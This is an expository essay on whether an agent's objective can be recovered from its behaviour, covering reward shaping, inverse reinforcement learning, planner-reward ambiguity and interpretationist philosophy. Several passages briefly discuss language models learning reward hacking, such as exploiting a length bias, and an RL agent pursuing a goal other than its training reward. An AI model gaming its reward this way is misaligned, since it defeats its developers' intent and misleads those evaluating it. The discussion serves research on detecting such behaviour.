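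The agent walks through B without stopping and settles in C, so it would be strange to conclude from R′ that it loves reaching B and dreads C. If an objective is what a system's choices serve to bring about, R and R′ are better seen as two notations for one objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the rules of the environment. They also connect shaping to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, since stretching the returns of whole routes, or moving their zero point, corresponds exactly to rescaling the rewards and applying potential shaping. Adding 1 to the reward for every step is also potential shaping, with Φ = −10 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

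However, the two notations are equivalent only at one discount factor. Suppose an engineer copies the rewards in R′ into a new agent whose γ is 0.87. From B, going on to C still gives a return of −4, but staying for ever now gives −0.5 ÷ 0.13, or about −3.85. The new agent therefore walks to B and stops, while an agent with R and the same discount factor still goes to C. If Φ(B) had been 12, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 would have been enough to make the agent with R′ stop at B. A full statement of an objective must therefore include the discount factor as well as the reward function.

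Some agents have no single discount factor. People seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of something like 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home (0). After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home, even though the rewards have not changed.

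Only exponential discounting, with weights that are powers of a fixed γ, always avoids such reversals. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of agents who discount in other ways generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. It is also unclear whether the best policy for the gym member includes exercising in the first place, because the person's earlier and later preferences disagree and the rewards don't determine which should count.

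### What an agent's mistakes add

An agent that makes the right kind of mistakes reveals more about its objective than a perfect agent does. Suppose a mouse can choose between three exits, which lead to cheese (worth 1), the corner (worth 0.9) and an empty square (worth 0). A perfect mouse always takes the exit to the cheese. It would do the same if the corner were worth nothing, so we can't tell from its choices how much it values the corner.

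A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 5, the mouse goes to the cheese 62% of the time and to the corner 38%. If the corner were worth nothing, it would go to the cheese nearly 99% of the time. The ratio of two actions' probabilities therefore reveals the difference between their values, much as the 60% gamble revealed the value of the corner. The constant reward function no longer fits all behaviour, since it predicts that the agent will take all actions equally often.

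Skalse and Abate work out exactly what an observer can learn about each kind of agent's reward function from its full policy and the rules of its environment. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, its policy determines its reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so the observer can recover the complete ranking.

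An optimal agent's behaviour reveals much less. It fits every reward function that makes the same actions optimal, and except in trivial cases these functions rank the other policies differently. To narrow the reward function down even this far, the observer must see every optimal action. If two routes are equally good and the mouse always takes the left one, the observer can't tell whether the right one is worse.

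How much an observer can learn from the agent's mistakes depends on their form. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who is wrong about β still recovers the right ranking, because the error only rescales the rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error about such an agent is guaranteed to be harmless in this way. An observer who only wants to know which actions are best can tolerate more errors, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often.

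### When the environment changes

Both kinds of leftover ambiguity are harmless as long as the agent stays in the same environment, but once the environment's rules change, redistribution can reverse the agent's apparent goal. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way.

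In the example, suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, including diagonals, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each right diagonal, but 1 for going straight left and −2 for each left diagonal. Trying to go right has an expected reward of 1 under the first function and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. The expected rewards of the other three actions also match, so two agents with these reward functions would behave identically, including in their mistakes. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent moves straight in whatever direction it chooses. Going right then has the highest reward under the first function, while going left has the highest under the second.

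Skalse and Abate measure such disagreements with STARC, a family of distances between reward functions that ignores differences due to shaping, redistribution or scale. In the standard version, the distance runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They prove that if the new rules differ from the old ones in even one state, some reward functions that fit the behaviour under the old rules are as far apart as possible under the new ones. Any change in the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions make a difference.

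These are worst cases, and the second reward function on the slippery grid is peculiar, so an observer might reasonably favour the first. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function is probably simple, and the observer looks for a simple one, the inferred function may well be close to the truth, as long as none of the simple candidates is badly misleading. But the observer is then relying on an assumption about simplicity as well as on behaviour, and simplicity depends on the language the observer uses to describe rewards.

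The coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that two ordinary goals can be just as hard to tell apart. In the training levels, any run that earned a reward for touching the coin would also have earned one for reaching the end of the level, so every policy, good or bad, would have had the same return under either reward function. Even a complete record of the agent's mistakes would not have distinguished the two functions, because they differ only on events that never happened in training, such as touching a coin halfway through the level.

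Moving the coin was enough to show that the agent's behaviour fit the goal of reaching the end of the level rather than the coin. But it still fit other goals, too. "Reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" predict the same behaviour in any level that runs from left to right, so an observer would have to build a level that turns back on itself to tell them apart.

### Letting the observer build the mazes

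If new environments reveal so much, an observer who can choose them should be able to settle most questions. Amin and Singh turn this idea into a procedure with a guarantee. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity that keep observers from identifying a reward function. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the function's scale and zero point. It never goes away, but they regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the agent hasn't been in an environment where the difference between two reward functions would change its behaviour.

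In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also care a little about another square, y, that lies on the way. Moving the walls shows that it cares about both, because it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If the agent's discount factor were 0.9 and it stayed at whichever square it reached, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 would mean that it valued y at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, as much as x.

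For an observer who can build any environment at all from a fixed set of states, the procedure has two stages:

1. The observer finds the best and the worst state by a knockout tournament. The states are in pairs, and in each pair the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state. Where it settles shows which it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
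2. In every other state, the agent can stay for ever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds from one environment to the next, halving the range of possible values each time.

The second stage builds von Neumann and Morgenstern's gamble into a maze. With 1,024 states, the observer needs thirty environments in all: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten to estimate every other state's reward to within about a thousandth of the gap between the best and worst rewards. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

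Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only add and remove walls in a 10 by 10 grid, because real experimenters can't build a maze in which one step takes a mouse from a corner to a random choice between two distant squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. After 25 mazes, it fell to 0.27 when they chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and to 0.97 when they chose mazes at random. The difference matters because an error of 0.97 can make a square worth 1 look almost worthless.

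This is the best result available for inferring goals from behaviour, but it depends on several assumptions. The agent has to act optimally in every environment, including ones it has never seen. A trained network such as the maze-solving mouse doesn't work out a new optimal policy when someone moves the walls. It runs the same weights on a new picture, and may get lost. The procedure also requires the observer to see the agent's choice in every state, and the agent to keep the same rewards throughout.

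Amin and Singh also assume that rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in. The corridor ambiguity disappears under this assumption because their framework cannot express the shaped rewards, which gave the agent 4.5 for moving from A to B but −0.5 for staying in B.

Their result also depends on the list of states that the observer supplies. Suppose the list records where objects are but not what colour they are, and the agent wants yellow things. Because the list leaves out colour, the agent's rewards will seem to change from maze to maze, and no experiment will find a fixed reward for each state. So within an agreed set of concepts, an observer can find a rational agent's objective without knowing how the agent encodes it, but the procedure doesn't show which concepts to use.

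### Recovering the rewards of language models

Researchers have recently tried to infer the rewards of language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers roughly as people would, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Sometimes it learns reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as a bias towards long answers.

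In this setting the mathematics is simpler, because each answer can count as a single action. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after this training. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength k, for moving away from the original model. If P₀(y | x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and P(y | x) is the probability after ideal training on a reward function R, then

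R(x, y) = k log[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) depends on the prompt but not the answer. An answer that training has made more likely must have had a relatively high reward. The unknown c(x) plays the part of the potential in the corridor, since it moves the zero point separately for each prompt. The two models' behaviour can show which of two answers to the same question has the higher reward, but not whether a good answer to one question earns more than a good answer to another.

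Beigi and colleagues estimate R by training a new network to pick out one answer from the trained model among four from the original. They checked the method on versions of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. In their introduction they claim at least 0.89 in every case, but only one correlation in their results table is that high. When two answers were compared, the same one had the higher reward under both the reconstructed and true rewards in 84% to 88% of pairs.

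Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model again, using the reconstructed reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to those of the model it was imitating 46% to 49% of the time, so it showed almost no preference between them. This is a good result for imitation but weaker evidence about the reward, because a standard method that copies the trained model's preferences without building a separate reward function did slightly better, with 49.6% against 48.1%. Beigi and colleagues accept that many reward functions could produce the same behaviour. They say they don't need the exact one, only one that explains how training changed the model.

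Their reconstruction does have practical uses. They split the new network's score into parts, found the parts that were unusually high on known examples of reward hacking, and used those parts to detect more. Training against them cut a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. They needed perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so someone already had to know what to look for.

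Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, take a different approach called failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning. They trained much smaller models, of 135 million to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from before this training and one from after. Their method learns a reward function from these pairs. It gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the function being learned scores in the wrong order or nearly equally, and requires a larger gap between their two scores.

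In practice, the rewards inferred by the failure-aware method worked better than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning. A model trained afresh with them produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with about 9% with the standard method's rewards and 4% with the true reward.

It is less clear whether the learned reward functions were closer to the true reward. Patel and colleagues measured this with a version of STARC on which lower scores are better. They write that the version of their method that finds failures without labelled data had the lowest error, but in their table it has the highest, at 0.822 or 0.850 depending on the variant, compared with 0.686 and 0.709 for the standard methods. Only the versions that used true toxicity labels to find failures did better than the standard methods, with 0.628 and 0.669. Yet one of the variants without labels was the best at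 telling preferred answers from rejected ones. If the table is right, a reward function can become better at predicting preferences while moving further from the reward that produced them.

Patel and colleagues also prove that their extra requirements shrink the set of reward functions that fit the data. The proof is correct but establishes less than it seems to. Suppose the method requires a gap of 0.8 between the scores of two answers. A reward function that scores them 0.3 and 0.2 fails, but the same function multiplied by ten scores them 3 and 2 and passes. Apart from exact ties, the stricter requirement therefore excludes scales and not rankings, and scale was never an important part of the ambiguity. In practice the method also penalises large corrections, so the requirements can still affect which reward function it selects.

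Both groups judge success by comparing the inferred reward with the one used in training. That is a fair test of the method if the model learned to pursue its training reward. But the coin agent was rewarded in training for getting the coin, while its behavioural objective was to reach the end of the level. A perfect method applied to that agent across varied levels should infer a reward different from the training reward, so it would fail this test.

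## Separating what an agent wants from how it plans and what it believes

Inferring a goal from choices is much easier when the observer already knows how the agent turns goals into choices. Amin and Singh assumed that the agent always acts optimally, while Skalse and Abate worked out what follows if its mistakes have a known pattern. Neither assumption is safe for people, who forget things and plan badly, or for a trained network that gets lost when the walls in its environment are moved. The observer then has to infer from the same behaviour both what the agent wants and how well it pursues that goal.

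### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner may be rational, biased or perverse. The pair fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the rules of the environment and what the agent does in every state, so watching the agent longer would add no information.

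They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Planners that seem less contrived than that one cause the same problem. In the same corridor with squares A, B and C, suppose the cheese is on C, the discount factor is still 0.9, and the mouse always moves right until it reaches C. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit its move from B.

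| Planner | Reward function | Why the mouse moves right from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises the return | 1 for reaching the cheese | Going now gives 1, waiting a step gives 0.9 |
| Minimises the return | −1 for reaching the cheese | Going now gives −1, waiting a step gives −0.9 |
| Always moves right | 0 for everything | The planner ignores rewards |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move to the right | Moving right gives 1, anything else gives 0 |

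If reaching the cheese gives a reward of −1, an agent that maximises reward will stay away from it, but the minimising mouse will go straight there because it seeks the lowest reward.

More experiments don't remove the ambiguity. If the observer moves the cheese to the left and the mouse follows it, the rule "always moves right" is wrong, but a longer fixed rule can include the new behaviour. The minimising planner fits the results of every possible experiment, because in any maze the route that maximises a return also minimises its negative.

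The maximising and minimising pairs could be read as two notations for one objective, like a reward function before and after potential shaping, so that both mice are after the cheese. This reading is fair for the mouse, and it makes the theorem less of a problem for behavioural objectives than it first appears. The difference matters when someone takes the reward function out of the pair and gives it to a different planner. A helper trying to give the mouse what it values would bring the cheese closer if it used one reward function and hide the cheese if it used the other.

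Armstrong and Mindermann are interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them and then try to provide it. People sometimes act against what they want, so an observer can't define their goals as whatever their behaviour achieves. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may have wanted it all along, or the advertisement may have overridden what they wanted. Each explanation pairs a goal with a way of planning, and both pairs predict the purchase.

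The possible loss from guessing wrong is large. Suppose that the right kind of help is worth 1 to the mouse and the wrong kind −1. A helper that always brings the cheese falls short of the best possible result by 2 if that is the wrong kind of help. One that tosses a coin averages 0, so it falls short by 1 whichever reward function is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible one.

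### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Scientists who have several theories that fit the data often choose the simplest. Perverse planners and planners that ignore rewards seem to be just what this habit should exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't exclude them. They measure simplicity by description length, and they assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, need only short programs. (In a rigged language any pair can be the simplest.) The proof has four steps:

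1. Any pair that fits the agent also yields its policy, because one can run the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines produce a planner that always follows this policy, with zero reward. A few lines also produce a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both parts of that pair gives another.
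3. These three degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair there is.
4. Reversing the signs of both parts of any pair takes very little extra code. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

A degenerate pair that is almost as simple as the shortest pair can still be far less probable. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, every extra bit halves the probability of a theory. Suppose the true pair is the shortest way to produce the policy. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the true pair plus perhaps 20 bits of wrapping, and simplicity would favour the true pair by about a million to one. To show that simplicity picks the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be much longer than the shortest one. They offer this as a conjecture and say that their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

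They use "the true pair" to mean one that agrees with reasonable human judgements about which choices are mistakes. Such a pair is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. The pair with a fixed rule and no rewards implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

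Armstrong and Mindermann add that the policy doesn't seem to contain this detail, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what was irrational. American and Indian observers explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. No one has found a simple way to infer people's biases from their behaviour, although people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years.

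These considerations make it likely that the true pair is complicated, but a person's policy is complicated too. The conjecture also requires that no short program could work out the biases from the policy, and a long history of failure is only weak evidence for that. The argument may also prove too much. "Laws of physics" that merely list every event in history would be only slightly longer than the shortest description of that history, yet physicists have relied on simplicity with success. But physicists can also test a law by its predictions, which would not help here because every pair predicts the same behaviour.

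The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. The two programs may differ by only a few bits, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. A difference of three bits would make one pair eight times as probable as its opposite, which is weak evidence about whether someone loves or hates something.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a penalty for slow programs doesn't rule out the fixed-rule planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow someone to divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each.

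### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to David Hume's view that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so on this account they must share such assumptions.

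Even weak assumptions rule out many explanations of the mouse's behaviour. If the observer assumes that the mouse takes better actions more often than worse ones, by the standards of its own reward function, that excludes the minimising mouse but not the mouse that enjoys moving right for its own sake. Assuming also that rewards depend only on where the mouse ends up excludes that one too. A mouse that likes to be as far to the right as possible still fits the behaviour and both assumptions.

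Such assumptions can also mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods that treat mistakes as random noise infer the wrong preferences when an agent keeps making the same mistake. A smoker who tries to quit every January and fails would look like someone content to smoke.

Asking an agent what it wants also requires assumptions about the agent. If a person on the sofa says that she would rather be exercising, her statement is itself behaviour, so the complete policy already includes it, and every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces those words. To infer what she wants from what she says, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. This assumption is usually sensible, but it might not hold for a model trained to give pleasing answers.

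A better reply is that in some systems we know the planner from the architecture. In the agent PlaNet, for example, ordinary code picks the plan that a separate scoring model rates highest. The engineers wrote that code, so they know whether it maximises or minimises the score. The theorem doesn't count against this reply, because it covers only what can be inferred from the policy alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an agent's algorithm can reveal more than its policy does, and illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has three kings and two tens, counting the cards she shares with Bob. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from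 his manner that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though they attribute opposite desires and opposite beliefs to her.

Now suppose Alice is a program. One version calculates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which version wants the money, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. The variables of a trained network have no such labels, so the observer first has to establish what its internal states represent, and there may be no separate part that could be called "reward".

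Knowing how a system was trained helps in a similar, limited way. The rewards in training depend only on what the system does, and a network that reverses the sign of the reward and then plans to minimise the result does the same as a network that plans to maximise the original reward. Training favours the network without the reversals only if it is easier to learn. That is plausible, and researchers can investigate it by experiment, but it is a claim about how training works and doesn't follow from the training reward.

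We can't infer what an agent wants from the reward function used in training either, as the agent that ignored the coin showed. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar proposal about people that treats biases as efficient shortcuts for the conditions in which humans evolved. They reply that this assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false.

### Trading belief against desire

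The poker hand raises a problem even for agents that plan perfectly. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all states of the world, of each state's probability times the utility of the action in that state. An observer who sees only the agent's choices sees only the effect of these products, and halving a probability while doubling the matching utility leaves the product unchanged.

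A mouse is deciding whether to cross a kitchen for some cheese. The cat may be awake or asleep. Staying in the hole is worth 0 either way.

| | Chance that the cat is awake | Utility of crossing, cat awake | Utility of crossing, cat asleep | Expected utility of crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse 1 | 0.2 | −20 | 9 | 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 9 = 3.2 |
| Mouse 2 | 0.1 | −40 | 8 | 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2 |

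Mouse 2 thinks the cat is half as likely to be awake but dreads that twice as much. Its utility when the cat is asleep must be 8 instead of 9, because it gives that state a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8. If the observer rescales the utility of every other action by the same factors, the two mice rank all the actions the same way. In general, an agent with probabilities q(s) and utilities u(a, s) chooses exactly as one with probabilities q′(s) and utilities u(a, s) × q(s)/q′(s), as long as both give every possible state a nonzero probability.

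Watching the mice learn doesn't help us tell them apart. Suppose both hear a noise that is four times as likely if the cat is awake as if it is asleep. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cat is awake rises to 0.5 for Mouse 1 and to 4/13, or about 0.31, for Mouse 2. Crossing now has an expected utility of −5.5 for Mouse 1 and about −6.8 for Mouse 2, so both stay at home. All of Mouse 2's expected utilities are now 16/13 of Mouse 1's, so both mice still rank their options in the same order.

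The observer might offer each mouse a choice between a bet that gives it a crumb if the cat is awake and a spinner that gives it a crumb with probability 0.15. If a crumb is worth the same to the mice whether or not the cat is awake, a mouse that puts the chance of the cat being awake at 0.2 should take the bet, and a mouse that puts it at 0.1 should take the spinner. But if Mouse 2, which puts it at 0.1, values a crumb twice as much when the cat is awake, it will take the bet too. The test works only with an assumption about what the mice want, and their choices can't confirm that assumption.

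### Predicting choices in a changed environment

An observer might try to predict what the agent will do without finding its exact beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how far this is possible. They treat the agent as if it used a causal model of its environment to choose the decision with the highest expected utility. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer sees those decisions, their effects and the resulting utility.

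The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants patients to be healthy. Blood pressure is naturally at a certain level in 40% of patients. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

In the original data, 40% of patients naturally have that blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half of them, or 20% of all patients. The other 60% have a different blood pressure, so the data don't show how either treatment would work for them once the drug has changed it. The AI's model may contain any answer for these patients.

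Suppose its model predicts that treatment 1 will fail for all of this 60% and treatment 0 will work for all of them. Treatment 1 then helps 40% of patients and treatment 0 helps 80%, so the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Bellot and colleagues prove that this preference can be no lower. Their bound for this case is

P₁(healthy, level) + P₀(ill, level) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

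where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions of patients under each treatment in the original data, and "level" means that the patient was naturally at the relevant blood pressure. The corresponding bound on the AI's preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The bound becomes useful when the new environment resembles the old one. If 80% of patients had naturally been at the relevant level, with the same success rates, treatment 1 would have helped at least 80% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 60%. The AI's preference for treatment 1 would then be at least 0.2 under every model that fits the data, so the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

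Other changes make prediction harder. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the preference can be anything from −1 to 1, and no amount of data from the original environment narrows that range. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the bounds loosen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They tighten if the AI is also grounded in other environments, or if the observer knows something about what causes what. These bounds are worst cases because they allow for every causal model that fits, however odd. A real system's model may be much more ordinary, but the observer would need some reason to think so.

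So far the observer has known the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measure its designers use. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, there are no useful bounds. If the AI's notion counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the designers' measure does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. The observer can't get the 90% figure from the AI's choices, although the purpose of studying those choices may have been to find out what the AI was pursuing.

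### Recovering a model of the world when the goal is known

Some recent theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they show that a sufficiently capable agent's policy determines an accurate model of its environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. An observer sets a hidden variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and watches which of two treatments it chooses. As α rises, a good agent switches treatments at the point where their expected utilities are equal, and this equality gives the observer an equation about the agent's beliefs.

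For example, suppose treatment A can work only when the hidden variable is 1, treatment B can work only when it is 0, and every cure is worth 1. If an agent switches from B to A when the probability α that the variable is 1 reaches 0.25, it must believe that 0.25 × a = 0.75 × b, where a and b are the treatments' success rates in the patients they can help. The agent therefore believes A is three times as effective as B.

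The observer can repeat this with many interventions until the equations determine the whole causal model of whatever affects the agent's utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that its utility depends on. The recovered model is exact if the agent always responds optimally and approximate if it nearly does.

Inferring the success rates from the switch point requires knowing how much the agent values each cure. An agent that thinks the treatments are equally effective but cares three times as much about curing A's patients also switches at α = 0.25. Here again, different combinations of beliefs and desires produce the same behavior, and the theorem avoids this problem only because the observer knows the agent's utility.

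*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that accept goals as instructions and carry them out over many steps. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a robot is to slip when it steps onto a wet tile. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives: turn left first and then cross the tile ten times, slipping at most k times, or turn right first and then cross it ten times, slipping more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which alternative it treats as more achievable.

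If the true chance of slipping is 0.3, the probability of at most two slips in ten is 0.38, and the probability of at most three is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The observer concludes that three slips in ten is typical and estimates the chance at 0.3. With longer goals the estimate gets more precise. If p is the true probability of some result, n is the greatest number of subgoals in a chain that the robot can handle, and its success rate on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error is at most

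√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.07. Even a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) reveals p to within about 0.07 if it can handle chains of 1,001 subgoals. However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy gives no useful bound on these probabilities, even if the policy is optimal.

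The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but requires δ to be below 0.5 for agents that act at random. The slipping example shows why. A robot that chooses its first turn by tossing a coin and then does its best succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one, and its first turn reveals nothing.

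These theorems don't contradict the bounds for the medical AI, because they assume an observer who sees far more of the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from behaviour in one or a few environments. The world-model theorems use the agent's responses to a large family of interventions or goals, including goals nobody would set except to test it.

The theorems also don't identify what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goal given a policy and a world model. Their own method finds the world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of these to find the third. Levine notes that without further assumptions an observer can't recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour, even in principle,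 because many combinations produce the same behaviour.

However, the observer doesn't need to know the goal perfectly. Suppose the robot secretly values the "more than k slips" alternative three times as much as the other. In the test with ten crossings, it now turns left only when k reaches 4, and the observer estimates the chance of slipping at 0.4 instead of 0.3. With 1,000 crossings, the same preference shifts the estimate by only about 0.01. The theorem allows for this because the robot still succeeds at least a third as often as a perfect one. But the theorem does require the robot to make a real attempt at the goals it receives. The mouse in the maze doesn't receive any, so the observer has no known goal to start from.

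## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists think that once attributing a goal to an agent explains and predicts its behaviour well, there is no further fact to find about what its goal is. When several goals fit everything the agent does, they therefore deny that one of them must be the real one that the observer has failed to find. If they are right, an objective is independent of its encoding, because the encoding does not affect whether the attribution is correct.

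Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, name the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent interpretationists. As they describe the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. An interpreter therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together. This was a problem for someone watching the two mice in the kitchen, who could explain the same choices by a stronger belief that a cat was near or by a greater fear of it. An interpretationist can say that there is no further fact about which explanation is correct.

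### What makes an attribution correct

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a system. Someone playing against a chess computer could work out the currents in its circuits (the physical stance), read its program and assume that it runs properly (the design stance), or assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will find a good move (the intentional stance). Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

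Attributing a goal to a system explains its behaviour only if it lets us predict something we couldn't have predicted otherwise. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considers attributing to a lectern the desire to stay where it is, and rejects the attribution because it adds no predictions. The same objection applies to attributing to a bottle cap the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

On this account, two different attributions can explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and both predict her well, but go wrong on different occasions. No deeper fact would then make one of them right. He thinks such ties are possible in principle but hard to find, and he later illustrated this by composing a tiny crossword with two equally good solutions. A second solution is harder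 to find when the puzzle is larger.

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) concerns an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe which sentences he accepts as true, and when. Suppose he says a certain word whenever it rains. He may mean "rain" and be right every time, or mean "sunshine" and be wrong every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter prefers attributions of meaning and belief that make the speaker mostly right and consistent by her own standards. Davidson later extended the approach to desires. He holds that an attribution is correct if a fully informed interpreter could arrive at it. If several attributions pass this test, he compares them to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same facts in different ways.

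In a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis starts from all the physical facts about a person, including those inside his head. He then lists constraints on any acceptable attribution of beliefs and desires. For instance, the person should mostly believe what his evidence supports and want what someone with his history might reasonably want, and his actions should serve his desires if his beliefs are true. The correct attribution is the one that best fits the constraints overall.

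Lewis accepts that when no attribution fits perfectly, several may be equally good compromises. But if two substantially different attributions both fitted perfectly, he would conclude that philosophers had missed a constraint. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argues for a constraint that favours attributions that refer to natural properties. On this view, an agent that collects yellow gems wants yellow gems, not gems that are "yellow before 2050 and blue afterwards". This would make objectives largely independent of the observer's vocabulary, but only if some properties really are more natural than others.

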